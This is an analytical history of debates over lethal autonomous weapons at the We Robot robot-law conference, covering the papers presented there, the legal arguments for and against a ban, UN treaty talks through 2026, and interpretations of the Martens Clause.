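# The debate over lethal autonomous weapons at the We Robot conference

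## Conference programmes: what We Robot discussed about weapons, and when

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A remotely piloted drone does not qualify, because a person picks the target and fires. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, similarly defines lethal autonomy as the ability to attack "without human initiation nor confirmation". Governments have discussed such weapons at the United Nations since 2014. Some academics began discussing them earlier, including at We Robot, an annual conference on robot law and policy first held in Miami in April 2012.

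Three law professors founded We Robot: Michael Froomkin of the University of Miami, Ryan Calo, now of the University of Washington, and Ian Kerr of the University of Ottawa, who died in 2019. The columnist Wendy Grossman recalls in the net.wars column *Catoptromancy* that they wanted lawyers and engineers to think together about robots before legal conflicts arose. The engineers have tended to be more sceptical. Grossman took the title of her column on the first conference, "A really fancy hammer with a gun", from the engineer Bill Smart.

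At We Robot, a discussant usually presents each paper instead of its author. The organisers put the papers online about a month ahead and expect everyone to read them. The discussant summarises and criticises the paper for at most ten minutes, the author has five minutes to reply, and the rest of the session is for the audience. We Robot set out these rules in its 2020 call for papers. There is only one track, so people who came for tort law or privacy also hear the papers on weapons. On panels, several papers share a session, with a moderator in some years and a single discussant in others.

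The conference programmes are good evidence of who took part and what the organisers thought worth scheduling, but of little else. A title seldom reveals the argument, a schedule does not record what the audience said, and neither can show that a session influenced a government or a campaign. Programmes are also plans, which can change. We Robot's *Program* (2018), a web page that the organisers first posted in August 2018 for the 2019 conference, has a notice from four days before the opening that two panels had swapped days. It also shows one discussant's name struck out and replaced with another's.

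The weapons papers assume some knowledge of international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict. Suppose a mortar crew is firing from the yard next to a clinic. The rule of distinction allows an attack on the crew and the mortar but forbids one aimed at the patients. Proportionality forbids even the attack on the crew if the civilian harm the attacker expects is excessive relative to the advantage of silencing one mortar. Military necessity permits only the force needed to silence the mortar, which rules out flattening the whole street. A person using an ordinary weapon makes these judgements while looking at the yard or a picture of it. If the weapon is autonomous, either the machine must make them or a commander must do so in advance, without knowing who will be in the yard when the weapon strikes.

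### 2012 and 2013: two panels before the diplomats met

The first We Robot conference, in 2012, ended on its second day, 22 April, with a panel on military robotics. Bernard Oxman moderated the panel, which had four papers. Oren Gross wrote on criminal responsibility for international crimes that "lethal autonomous robots" commit, and Kerr and Katie Szilagyi on how such robots would affect the principle of military necessity. Markus Wagner wrote on the "dehumanization" of international humanitarian law, and Richard O'Meara offered "some cautions" about the rules of war and robotic systems in general. Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology at The New School in New York, was on the 2012 programme only as discussant of a paper about machine agency, but he became the conference's most persistent voice on weapons.

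The panel took place before the campaign for a ban began. Human Rights Watch published its first report calling for a ban seven months later, in November 2012, the same month the US Defense Department issued its directive on autonomy in weapon systems.

By the second conference, held at Stanford on 8 and 9 April 2013, the disagreement over a ban was public. The theme was "Getting Down to Business", and the advance notice in Robohub's *We Robot* (2013) listed intellectual property, tort liability, legal ethics and privacy as topics, but the programme also included a panel on war, "Off The War Path", moderated by Calo. Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, two law professors who opposed a ban, joined Asaro, who supported one. Robohub links two papers to the session, one comparing autonomous weapons with self-driving cars and the other making the human-rights case for a ban.

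About two weeks later, on 23 April, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched publicly in London. It is an international coalition of non-governmental organisations, and Asaro has served as one of its spokespeople, according to Open Roboethics' profile *Peter Asaro*. Later in 2013 the states that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a United Nations arms-control treaty, agreed by consensus to hold yearly informal talks on autonomous weapons. Righetti (2018) suggests that these talks can count as the first multilateral discussion of autonomous systems. The first talks took place in Geneva in May 2014.

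We Robot had therefore held two panels on the subject before states held their first meeting on it. The debate had begun before those panels, however. Asaro helped found the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics, in 2009, and Arkin was already publishing on how to keep armed robots within the law.

### 2014 to 2018: one paper on weapons

We Robot (2014) met in Miami a month before diplomats discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva, but it had no session on the subject. Asaro and Anderson, two of the three people who had argued about war at Stanford a year earlier, returned with papers on civilian life. Asaro spoke about low-altitude airspace and the future of public space in a panel on domestic drones, where Froomkin and Zak Colangelo spoke about the right of self-defence against robots. Anderson's paper was about how friendly robots might spread through society.

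The 2015 conference, in Seattle, had nothing on weapons either. Tech Policy Lab's *Watch We Robot 2015* (2015) has recordings of ten sessions, most with an abstract. The University of Washington School of Law's archive has the same ten, plus a keynote by the builder of R2-D2. Asaro took part in a session on the governance of robots.

Weapons returned to the programme in 2016, in a forty-five-minute session before lunch on the first day. The session covered a paper by Jason Millar and AJung Moon on how to engage the public on the ethics and governance of lethal autonomous weapons, with Asaro as discussant (We Robot, 2016). Two other papers that year were closely related. Madeleine Elish introduced the "moral crumple zone", her term for a human operator who takes the blame for the failure of a system he or she had little control over; Rebecca Crootof, a legal scholar then at Yale, was the discussant.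 Asaro's own paper asked whether Black lives would matter to a robot police officer, and Mary Anne Franks discussed it. Videos on Robohub's page *Considering the future of law and robotics* (2016) confirm that these sessions took place.

It is unclear whether the 2017 conference, at Yale, discussed weapons. Grossman's net.wars column *Have robot, will legislate* (2017) mentions no paper on weapons, but it covers three themes that struck her rather than listing the sessions. She describes two of that year's papers, both of which have since appeared elsewhere. *Framing Human-Automation Regulation* (Canellas, Miller and colleagues, 2020) dealt with regulating systems that combine people and automation, and *Beyond Airspace Safety* (Thomasen, 2018) with drones and women's privacy. These two papers were a small part of a two-day conference, and the rest could easily have included something on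 weapons.

A full agenda exists for We Robot 2018, and it lists no paper on autonomous weapons. Even Arkin, whom most people in the field associate with armed robots, was there as co-author of a paper on robots and city planning.

### 2019 to 2026: human control in general, and the police

*We Robot Preliminary Program, Update 1* (Froomkin, 2019) lists the most direct treatment of weapons law since the first conference, a paper by Marta Bo of the Asser Institute in The Hague on criminal responsibility for war crimes when soldiers and commanders deploy autonomous weapons. Its abstract (We Robot, 2019) focuses on mens rea, the mental state that a prosecutor must prove to win a conviction. The paper shared a panel on "Robot/Human Handoffs", moderated by Elish, with one paper on self-driving cars and another on software for lawyers. Four authors from the US military academy at West Point also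 had a poster on autonomous weapons and the changing laws of war.

Military robots had been a topic of their own in 2012, but that placing suggests that by 2019 the organisers saw autonomous weapons as one case of a wider problem, that of a person who hands a task to a machine and has to answer for the result. At the 2020 conference, held online because of the pandemic, Liam McCoy and six co-authors borrowed the phrase "meaningful human control" from the weapons debate for a paper on high-stakes partnerships between people and machines of any kind. In that debate the phrase stands for a proposed requirement that a person exercise real judgement over each use of force, though diplomats still dispute its exact content. Asaro was the paper's discussant (We Robot, 2020). It was one of seventeen papers, and none of the other titles concerns weapons of war.

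After that, the known programmes contain almost nothing on weapons. The schedule in *#WeRobot 2021 Starts Today!* (2021) has no paper on them, and neither do any of the ten posters in the longer programme that We Robot (2021) put online deal with them. The evidence for 2022 is weaker. Skolerobot's *Flott tittel på en robotkonferanse, We Robot 2022, og interessant program* (2022), a post on a Norwegian blog about robots in schools, reproduces a list of papers. The closest title is a question about whether police robot dogs are "Strolling Drones, RoboDogs, or Lethal Weapons?" However, the list looks incomplete, because the official announcement, University of Washington School of Law's *Coming This Fall* (2022), names more than a dozen speakers who are not on it. We can therefore say only that no known paper from 2022 dealt with weapons of war.

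We Robot (2023), in Boston, had a session on regulating police robots, with a paper by Max Isaacs, Farhang Heydari and Barry Friedman, but no session on military robots. The organisers skipped 2024 to return to their old April date. The full programme in Windsor Law's *We Robot 2025* (2025) has no paper on weapons, and lists Asaro and Millar as running the robot trivia quiz. We Robot (2026), held in Berlin in April, opened with a paper on how the European Union's AI Act applies to robots in public safety. It also had a panel on who is accountable when systems fail, but none of its titles was about war.

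Interest in robots and force continued, but its focus moved from soldiers to police officers. Policing was already a topic at the first conference in 2012, when the programme included a paper on automated law enforcement by a team that later gave its affiliations mostly as West Point. The change matters because police officers do not work under the law of armed conflict, so the rules of distinction and proportionality in the mortar example do not apply to an arrest.

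### What the organisers asked for

The organisers continued to ask for papers about weapons. The call for the 2017 conference gave five examples of suitable topics, including "Deployment of autonomous weapons in the military or law enforcement contexts". The 2020 call used the same words in a list of fifteen topics. The line is missing from the calls for 2022 and 2023 because the organisers had dropped the whole topic list (We Robot, 2022; We Robot, 2023). The 2023 announcement, *We Robot 2023 CFP* (2023), still places robots everywhere from the home "even to the battlefield", and Windsor Law's description of the 2025 conference has a similar phrase.

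We cannot tell from the programmes whether the organisers' call for weapons papers went unanswered. In 2019, the only year with a published figure, the committee accepted under 20 per cent of proposals (We Robot, 2019). It may have received many weapons papers and chosen papers on cars and privacy instead, or specialists may have stopped submitting work on weapons.

The second explanation is plausible. From 2014, people who worked on autonomous weapons had a diplomatic process to attend. Human Rights Watch (2016) was pressing the CCW's members to replace informal talks with a formal Group of Governmental Experts and to aim for a binding prohibition. By November 2017 such a group was meeting in Geneva, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Report on Activities* (2018). A general robotics conference had less to offer them than in 2012. But this is a guess based on timing, and the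 list of rejected proposals that could test it is not public.

### The books, and two easy mistakes about authors

The conference's book, *Robot Law*, gives a different impression of how much attention We Robot paid to war. Calo, Froomkin and Kerr edited it for Edward Elgar and launched it over lunch at the 2016 conference, straight after the Millar and Moon session. The last of its five parts is on war and contains two of the fourteen chapters. One is the Kerr and Szilagyi paper from the 2012 panel, with "Killer Robots" replacing "Lethal Autonomous Robots" in the title. The other is Asaro's chapter on the Martens Clause, a treaty provision from 1899 that keeps people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no specific rule applies. A second volume followed in 2025, and its table of contents lists no chapter on war.

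The selection in the first volume is lopsided. It has no chapter by Gross, O'Meara and Wagner or by Anderson and Waxman, so nobody in the part on war argues against a ban, a position that had two of the three seats at Stanford. Both chapters in that part are by people who publicly supported a ban. Asaro was a spokesperson for the campaign, and Kerr was among the Canadian researchers who wrote to Prime Minister Justin Trudeau in November 2017 to ask for an international ban. Asaro was also the discussant who opened the conversation on Millar and Moon's paper in 2016. The organisers were open about his position and listed the International Committee for Robot Arms Control among his affiliations in the programme.

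Asaro seems to have written his chapter on the Martens Clause for the book, not for the conference. Twelve of the book's fourteen chapters recognisably continue papers or presentations from 2012 and 2013, often under almost the same title, but no list of sessions from 2012 to 2016 includes a paper on the Martens Clause. His paper for the 2013 panel was on human rights and the case for a ban, though he may have tried out parts of the chapter's argument on that panel. The Kerr and Szilagyi paper was presented in 2012, on a panel for which the programme lists a moderator but no discussant.

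The other mistake is to assume that Crootof presented her work on autonomous weapons at We Robot. She wrote some of the most widely read legal work on the subject and was often at the conference, but according to the known programmes she did not present that work there. In 2016 she was Elish's discussant. "An Internet of Torts", which she wrote, was on the 2018 programme with Sonia Katyal as discussant, and that year she also helped to lead a workshop on what law can realistically do and a group discussion of drones. She returned in 2022 as co-author, with Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, of "Humans in the Loop". Her articles on banning autonomous weapons and on who should pay for the harm they cause appeared in law reviews in 2015 and 2016. This account does not cover 2017, when the conference met at Yale, her own law school at the time.

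## Legal and ethical argument: should machines decide to kill?

Most critics of autonomous weapons ask whether a machine could obey international humanitarian law. On the 2012 panel, Ian Kerr and Katie Szilagyi asked how such machines would affect the law itself. In "Asleep at the Switch?" they argued that a new weapon changes what counts as militarily necessary, so the same rules come to permit more force even though nobody has amended them.

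Their argument starts from the claim that the law is neutral about technology, so the same principles govern a rifle, a missile and a robot. One of those principles is military necessity, but what is necessary depends on what the army can do. If the only way to silence the mortar crew firing from the yard next to a clinic is to send a squad across open ground, the commander may decide to put up with the fire. If a robot can cross that ground at no risk to the commander's own side, silencing the mortar becomes a realistic aim, and the force it takes becomes necessary. The rule has not changed, but more killing now satisfies it. This is why the paper's subtitle calls the robots a "force multiplier" of military necessity. A lawyer who accepts that the law is neutral about technology also has no ground for objecting to the robot as such.

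Anderson and Waxman, who oppose a ban on autonomous weapons, observe in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* that prohibitions on submarines and military aircraft eroded as more states found the weapons useful, until only rules about their use remained. One such rule, in a 1936 protocol, required a submarine to bring a merchant ship's crew to safety before sinking the ship. Submarines rarely had the room, and in the Second World War both sides sank ships without warning. The Nuremberg tribunal found that Admiral Karl Dönitz had broken the protocol but did not count this towards his sentence, partly because the British and Americans had done much the same. Bans do not always erode, though, and Anderson and Waxman also point out that the ban on poison gas has largely held.

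Distinction and proportionality limit what necessity can justify, up to a point. Distinction allows no exception for necessity, so nobody may aim at the clinic's patients, however useful that might be. Proportionality stays as strict as before, because silencing one mortar has the same military value whether a squad or a robot does it. New technology can even add duties. *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (Asaro, 2012) quotes a 2011 speech by Jakob Kellenberger, then president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, who suggested that a commander who could gain the same advantage with remotely controlled weapons, and with less harm to civilians, might have to consider using them.

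However, neither rule limits the number of attacks. Commanders judge proportionality one attack at a time, so a hundred strikes can all be lawful where an army without robots would have made ten. Proportionality also does not protect enemy soldiers, because their deaths do not count as civilian harm. Kerr and Szilagyi are therefore right about the total force the law permits, but their argument does not show that the law permits more civilian harm in any single attack. Whether armies with autonomous weapons would attack more often is an empirical question.

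In his paper, Markus Wagner argued that a machine cannot make the qualitative judgement that proportionality demands, and that delegating this judgement removes the human being around whom the law was built. Distinction at least resembles a sorting task, but proportionality requires someone to weigh probable deaths against a military gain, with no common unit, in circumstances that may change by the hour. Even Anderson and Waxman concede that no accepted formula exists and that the comparison is one of "apples and oranges".

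One of Wagner's examples is awkward for his own side. *The Next Drones* (Iacovelli 2012), an account of the panel, reports that he described a general on another continent who watched hours of video of a compound. Civilians were visible, and armed insurgents came and went. The general reasoned that the civilians should have known from the weapons that the compound might be a target, and he authorised the strike. This was poor legal reasoning by a senior officer with plenty of time to think, because civilians do not lose their protection by staying near armed men.

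Richard O'Meara, a retired brigadier general, said that hundreds of thousands of people are alive because soldiers learned to follow the existing rules, and that the rules protect soldiers on both sides.

### 2013: Asaro against Anderson and Waxman

A year later, the Stanford panel dealt directly with a ban, and Robohub posted a recording of the session. The papers behind the session set out the reasoning, but they do not show which of these points anyone made on stage. Asaro wrote his article in response to a brief that Anderson and Waxman published in 2012, and their longer essay dates from 2013.

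The US Air Force divides an attack into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Asaro calls a weapon autonomous if it performs the "target" or "engage" step without direct human control, regardless of how much of the rest is automated. His treaty would therefore prohibit a way of deciding to kill rather than a particular type of weapon, which he acknowledges is new in arms control.

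Asaro then argues that these steps require interpretation. For example, under Red Cross guidance, a civilian who joins in the fighting becomes a lawful target only if the act is likely to cause enough harm, would cause it directly, and is meant to help one side against the other. To decide whether a villager with a rifle meets all three tests, a soldier has to understand something of tactics, local custom and the villager's intentions. Asaro thought computers would not be able to do this for a long time, if ever. This part of the article is the most dated, because he wrote that no known computer system could weigh contradictory legal perspectives and draw insight from them. Language models now do a fair amount of that, though this does not make them reliable in combat.

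Asaro's main argument rests on due process, a person's right not to lose life or liberty without a proper procedure. He understands this as the right to appeal to another human being's understanding when questioning a rule or whether it fits the case. A machine cannot offer that understanding, so he considers any killing it decides on arbitrary, however accurate the machine becomes. Commanders may delegate the authority to kill, but only to someone who can bear responsibility for using it. If a machine could tell civilians from combatants better than soldiers can, Asaro would have it advise the soldiers. Putting a person in front of a button would not satisfy him either, because an operator without time, training or information may be "no better than an automaton".

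Asaro's argument is weakest where it applies due process, a courtroom standard, to war. An army may lawfully bomb enemy soldiers asleep in their barracks, without a hearing or a warning, and few lawyers would call that a denial of due process. In war, therefore, Asaro's right can require only that a person consider the killing beforehand. But a commander who sends an autonomous weapon into a stretch of desert where only enemy tanks operate has considered it. Asaro wants a human decision about the particular lives at stake in "each and every use of force". The disagreement is over how soon before the death that decision must be made and how specific it must be, and the principle of due process does not settle either question.

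Anderson and Waxman define the weapons similarly, but they start with how armies will gradually adopt them. At first, a scout robot points out enemy weapons to a soldier, who decides whether to fire. A later model fires unless the soldier vetoes it, and the next asks permission only when it expects civilian harm above a certain level. Each change meets a practical need. For instance, the enemy may jam the radio link, or missiles may arrive too fast for a person to react.

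They conclude that a ban is unworkable. Negotiators will not agree on where along this path the prohibition should begin, the states most likely to build the weapons will not accept it, and the underlying technology has too many civilian uses to police. They also think a ban could do harm. Soldiers make mistakes out of fear, panic and vengeance. If machines could one day aim more precisely, a ban would lead to more civilian deaths, and nobody would know they were preventable, because the better weapon would never have existed. For this reason, they consider a ban on development, which Human Rights Watch had called for, especially dangerous.

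Anderson and Waxman would instead apply existing law early and let shared norms develop gradually. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to check whether a new weapon is lawful. Reviewers could approve an autonomous weapon for undersea warfare, where there are few civilians, but refuse it for fighting in cities. Early systems could follow strict rules, such as never firing when a person is within a set distance of the target. Governments would publish their standards and compare them with those of allies, and codes of conduct would develop from there. Anderson and Waxman admit that defence ministries are naturally inclined to discuss little or nothing.

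Asaro replies to the 2012 brief that no technology is inevitable. He notes that electric cars had existed for a century, yet few people thought a general switch to them was inevitable. He sees gradual development as a reason for alarm because a series of small steps, none of which seems too awful, can lead to a result that everyone would have refused at the start. He also argues that a ban can be useful without being completely effective. The treaties on landmines and cluster munitions did not eliminate either weapon, but they made both harder to produce profitably and to use without repercussions.

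The two sides barely engage with each other on the moral principle. Anderson and Waxman say that one either accepts it or does not, and they reject it. They hold that a weapon must meet the standard the law sets, and that whether a human or a machine meets it is not the deepest moral question. Asaro answers that his principle also has support in the law of war, which assumes human agents throughout. The law does assume this, but its drafters had no machines to exclude and did not prohibit them by assuming human agents. Anderson and Waxman's 2013 essay does not address Asaro's due-process argument.

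Asaro also disagrees with Anderson and Waxman about whether making war safer would make it more common. He fears that governments will fight more readily when they risk fewer of their own soldiers. Anderson and Waxman reply that giving up protection for soldiers and civilians in order to restrain politicians amounts to holding those people hostage.

Anderson and Waxman use a comparison with self-driving cars to weaken the moral principle. They expect people to hand life-or-death functions to cars and surgical robots because the machines prove safer. A public used to that may come to expect the same of weapons, and may even find it immoral to withhold them. In a later post on Lawfare, they wrote that the programming and ethical issues are similar in both cases. The comparison is a stronger reply to the claim that machines can never be reliable enough than it is to Asaro's argument. A car is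 meant to avoid killing people, while a weapon is meant to kill its target, and a person can trust a machine to avoid people without trusting it to choose which of them to kill.

Much of the dispute depends on facts that neither side had in 2013. Field tests could show whether a machine distinguishes civilians from combatants better than soldiers do, and whether operators with a veto have time to use it. The record of past treaties is evidence about whether states would obey a ban. Argument alone can establish only what each position commits its holder to. If every fact turned out as Anderson and Waxman hope, Asaro could still hold his principle, but he would have to forbid a weapon that saves civilians. Anderson and Waxman would have to accept a killing that no person had specifically considered, provided the machine met the legal standard. Neither side has shown by argument that either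 consequence is unacceptable.

### Robot police

Asaro had already claimed in his 2012 article that the principle covers policing, border control and the guarding of prisoners. He developed the point in 2016, in a We Robot paper on robot police and Black lives and in a journal article, "Hands Up, Don't Shoot!".

The argument against letting machines decide to kill is stronger in policing than in war. Soldiers may attack enemy soldiers because of their status, but police officers may generally shoot only to stop an immediate threat, so they have to judge what a frightened or confused person is about to do. Engineers might teach a robot to recognise raised hands, but it is much harder to teach it to tell whether someone reaching into a jacket wants a gun or a wallet. A robot that learns from records of past policing may also learn the racial bias in them. The due process argument also applies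 better to policing, since a suspect has a right to a trial and an enemy soldier in battle does not. Asaro called on researchers in human-robot interaction to stop designing robots that use violence against people.

### Crootof on weapons that already exist

Asaro wanted a treaty before the weapons appeared, but in "The Killer Robots Are Here" (2015), Rebecca Crootof argued that it was too late. Anderson and Waxman had already mentioned the US Patriot and Phalanx systems and Israel's Iron Dome, which can shoot down incoming missiles without a human decision on each shot. Israel's Harpy, a drone that circles until it detects a radar and then dives into it, has been in service since the 1990s.

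Crootof also argued that such weapons are not inherently unlawful. The law forbids a weapon outright if nobody can aim it at a specific target or if it causes needless injury, and a weapon can be autonomous without having either flaw. Using one may still be unlawful in some places, such as a crowded street.

She then asked which qualities successful weapons bans had in common, and found that autonomous weapons lack most of them. The table applies the main qualities to autonomous weapons as of 2026.

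| Quality that favours a ban | Do autonomous weapons have it? |
|---|---|
| The weapon is ineffective, or other weapons can do its job | No. Human operators cannot match its speed, and it can work when the enemy jams communications |
| States understand its effects and have regulated similar weapons | Only partly. Landmines are the nearest precedent |
| Armed forces do not yet rely on it | No. Missile defences already do |
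| It causes needless injury or is inherently indiscriminate | No, though particular designs might |
| The ban can be clear and narrow | Doubtful, because human control comes in degrees |
| Other states can detect violations | Hardly. A software change can turn a remotely piloted drone into an autonomous one |
| The weapon is notorious enough to rouse the public | Yes |
| Enough states are committed to a ban | Many are, but not the leading military powers |

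The list is a useful guide, but it proves little because it comes from a small number of bans and does not show how much each quality matters. Antipersonnel landmines were cheap, useful and in service around the world, yet states banned them in the Ottawa Convention of 1997. Anderson and Waxman call that treaty an exception. Crootof favoured regulating how states use autonomous weapons.

### How the forecasts about a treaty have fared

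After three rounds of informal talks, the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems in 2016. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, they instructed the group in 2023 to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the instrument would be legally binding.

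Supporters of a treaty also went to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. It passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, by 152 votes to 4. According to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 163 states backed the 2026 resolution. Such resolutions show where most governments stand but do not oblige any state to give up a weapon.

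The expert group made more progress on a definition than Anderson and Waxman had expected when they called agreement on what counts as a prohibited autonomous weapon "unattainable". The draft in GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) provisionally describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. A year later, 128 countries agreed on a text that defines the weapons, according to an AFP story in Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

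A shared description is still far from a prohibition, however. Türkiye's delegate says in a United Nations transcript that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standards, and that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding treaty. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text.

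The decision fell to the CCW's review conference in Geneva in November 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegates to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen 2026, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). Brazil and six other states proposed opening negotiations. Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

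The CCW works by consensus, so one objection is enough to block a decision. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) describes how the wording of a proposal changed through the last night. It began as a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By about two in the morning it had become a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both the word "negotiate" and the prohibitions. By half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions were gone. Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), also describes the outcome as two more years of discussion with no commitment to binding rules. The UN's disarmament chief,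 Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the glass might be half empty.

Anderson and Waxman's central forecast, that a ban would gain little support among the states most likely to build the weapons, has held up well so far. Asaro was right that a ban could attract broad support, but after more than a decade of talks that support has not been enough to open negotiations in the CCW. His premise that the weapons did not yet exist no longer holds. Activists told the Associated Press that armed drones able to strike targets independently have already been used in some conflicts, though not widely.

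Løvold concludes that states that want binding rules must now pursue them outside the CCW, as opponents of landmines did in the 1990s. Such a treaty would not need the consent of Russia or the United States, but it would bind them only if they joined.

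## Treaty interpretation and opinion surveys: the Martens Clause and public conscience

No treaty bans autonomous weapons, so some of their opponents look for a prohibition, or the beginnings of one, in existing law. Their main candidate is the Martens Clause. Its modern version is Article 1(2) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that extended the protection the Geneva Conventions give to civilians. It provides that "in cases not covered by this Protocol or by other international agreements ...".

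The Martens Clause began as a compromise about military occupation, not new weapons. At the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, the great powers wanted a treaty defining what an occupying army could do, and smaller states objected that the proposed rules gave their civilians too little protection. According to Human Rights Watch (2018), the Russian diplomat Fyodor Martens broke the stalemate with a sentence for the preamble. Under it, people who fought an occupier could argue that custom, "the laws of humanity" and "the requirements of the public conscience" protected them even if the treaty did not cover them. The treaty did not define either phrase.

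According to a 2017 blog post by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the clause reappeared, with slightly different wording, in the Hague Convention of 1907, the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and the two protocols of 1977. It is also in the preamble to the CCW. The International Court of Justice regards it as customary law, which binds every state, but lawyers disagree about what it requires states to do.

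### Three readings

On the narrowest reading, the clause is a reminder that customary law may forbid an act even if no treaty does. Customary law comes from what states generally do in the belief that the law requires it. Britain took this narrow reading in the 1990s, when the International Court of Justice was considering nuclear weapons. It told the court that anyone who thought the weapons unlawful had to point to a customary rule against them. The United States took a similar position on autonomous weapons in 2015, when its delegates told the CCW that the clause "is not a rule of international law that prohibits any particular weapon", although they accepted that humanity and conscience were relevant to the moral debate. The weakness of this reading is that it gives the words "humanity" and "conscience" no purpose, and lawyers normally assume that every term in a treaty has one.

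The jurist Antonio Cassese treated the Martens Clause as an aid to interpretation. When a rule of humanitarian law is ambiguous, he argued, lawyers should choose the meaning that fits humanity and public conscience. In the case of the mortar crew next to the clinic, the rule of proportionality does not state whether a person must weigh the expected civilian harm shortly before the attack or whether a commander may do so hours earlier. On Cassese's reading, the clause could settle the question in favour of the stricter answer, but it could not create a new rule.

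On the broadest reading, the clause is a source of law in its own right, so a weapon that offends humanity or public conscience is unlawful even if no treaty or custom forbids it. The Red Cross's 2006 guide to reviewing new weapons takes this view. Earlier support comes from an American tribunal at Nuremberg, which called the clause "much more than a pious declaration".

The nuclear weapons case is the best available test of the broad reading, and its outcome counts against that reading. In its 1996 opinion, the court praised the clause as "an effective means of addressing the rapid evolution of military technology", but did not decide whether a state could lawfully use nuclear weapons in an extreme case of self-defence. The law student de Carvalho (2020) points out in *Of Killer Robots and Dictates of Public Conscience* that the judges did not rely on the clause to settle the matter, despite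 decades of public revulsion at the weapons. Since the court would not use the clause by itself against the hydrogen bomb, it seems unlikely to do so against an armed drone.

### Asaro's chapter on law being born

Peter Asaro's chapter in *Robot Law* is called "Jus nascendi, Robotic Weapons and the Martens Clause". The Latin means roughly "law being born". Asaro writes that the clause invites moral reflection on the role of humanity and conscience in "articulating and establishing new" humanitarian law. This is why he thinks the clause matters before any treaty exists, while people are still working out what the rule should be.

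Asaro gives some meaning to the Martens Clause's two vague phrases. According to de Carvalho, Asaro argues that the principles of humanity can be seen as stemming from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. That would bring in human dignity, which is central to the Declaration, and connect the clause to his 2012 human-rights argument.

Asaro defines conscience as "feeling compelled by, or believing in, a specific moral obligation or duty". This differs from opinion, since someone may support autonomous weapons because they are cheap, or oppose them after watching a film, without feeling any duty either way. Surveys can help show which way the public conscience leans, but Asaro thinks it is best sought in public forums where states and individuals try to put it into words. He also lists scholarship, art, private reflection and collective action as places to look.

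Asaro arrives at the norm of meaningful human control. Nuno Sousa e Silva, who reviewed the Edward Elgar volume for the journal *SCRIPTed*, reports that Asaro wants laws based on the Martens Clause and customary law to pre-empt autonomous weapons. He also reports that Asaro thinks humanitarian law already opposes using robots in war without such control.

These two claims depend on different readings of the clause. Asaro's argument that states should make a new law requires only that humanity and conscience be good reasons for making one, and even the American delegates accepted that they had a place in the moral debate. The claim that the law already requires human control is much harder to establish, because it depends on either the broad reading or a customary rule, and a customary rule is difficult to find when many armed forces already use autonomous missile defences.

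His account of conscience has its own difficulty because participants in public debate choose to take part, although debate is a better guide than a poll to people's considered beliefs. Campaigners, including Asaro, write more articles about autonomous weapons than people with no strong view. Somebody also has to decide when the debate has produced a norm, and the clause does not specify who.

### Crootof's objection

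In *The Killer Robots Are Here*, Crootof (2015) argued under the heading "The Inapplicability of the Martens Clause" that the clause adds little to the case for a ban. Her article appeared a year before *Robot Law*, so she was answering campaigners and Asaro's earlier work, not the chapter in that book.

She doubts that the clause applies at all, because it covers cases that no agreement covers, and the law of armed conflict, the law of the sea and several other bodies of law already govern autonomous weapons. This is her weakest point. General rules such as distinction apply to every weapon, so if they were enough to exclude the clause, it could never apply to any weapon. The Red Cross's commentary on the 1977 protocol describes the clause as a "dynamic factor" that keeps its principles in force however technology changes.

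Crootof is more convincing when she observes that lawyers usually use the clause to support other legal arguments and seldom rely on it alone. The nuclear weapons opinion supports this observation.

Her most interesting argument is that armed forces have used autonomous weapons for years, and nobody had accused the existing ones of violating humanity or public conscience. If such weapons were contrary to public conscience as a class, one would expect people to have objected. But most of the weapons she has in mind attack missiles, radars and vehicles. People may be silent about a gun that shoots down rockets and still object to one that targets infantry. Campaigners also use a narrower definition. Human Rights Watch wrote in 2018 that "fully autonomous weapons" did not exist yet, because it reserved the term for weapons without meaningful human control. By that definition, the lack of objections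 to Phalanx and Harpy doesn't show that the public accepts fully autonomous weapons.

Crootof distinguishes two readings rather than three. In her narrow version, humanity and conscience guide what states do, which is close to Cassese's position. Her conclusion that autonomous weapons are not inherently unlawful holds under both that version and the reminder reading. She needs her further arguments about silence and the weakness of the survey evidence only if the broad reading is correct.

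She is also closer to Asaro than her headings suggest. She called his principle that nobody may delegate the decision to kill "nonexistent" as law, but allowed that it might be an argument for creating a new legal norm. That description is compatible with Asaro's chapter, which is about emerging law.

### The campaign adopts the clause

Human Rights Watch cited the Martens Clause as one of several arguments in its first report on the weapons, in 2012. In August 2018, the month of a CCW meeting, it published *Heed the Call*, a whole report on the clause written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. The report repeatedly cites Asaro's chapter in its pages on public conscience.

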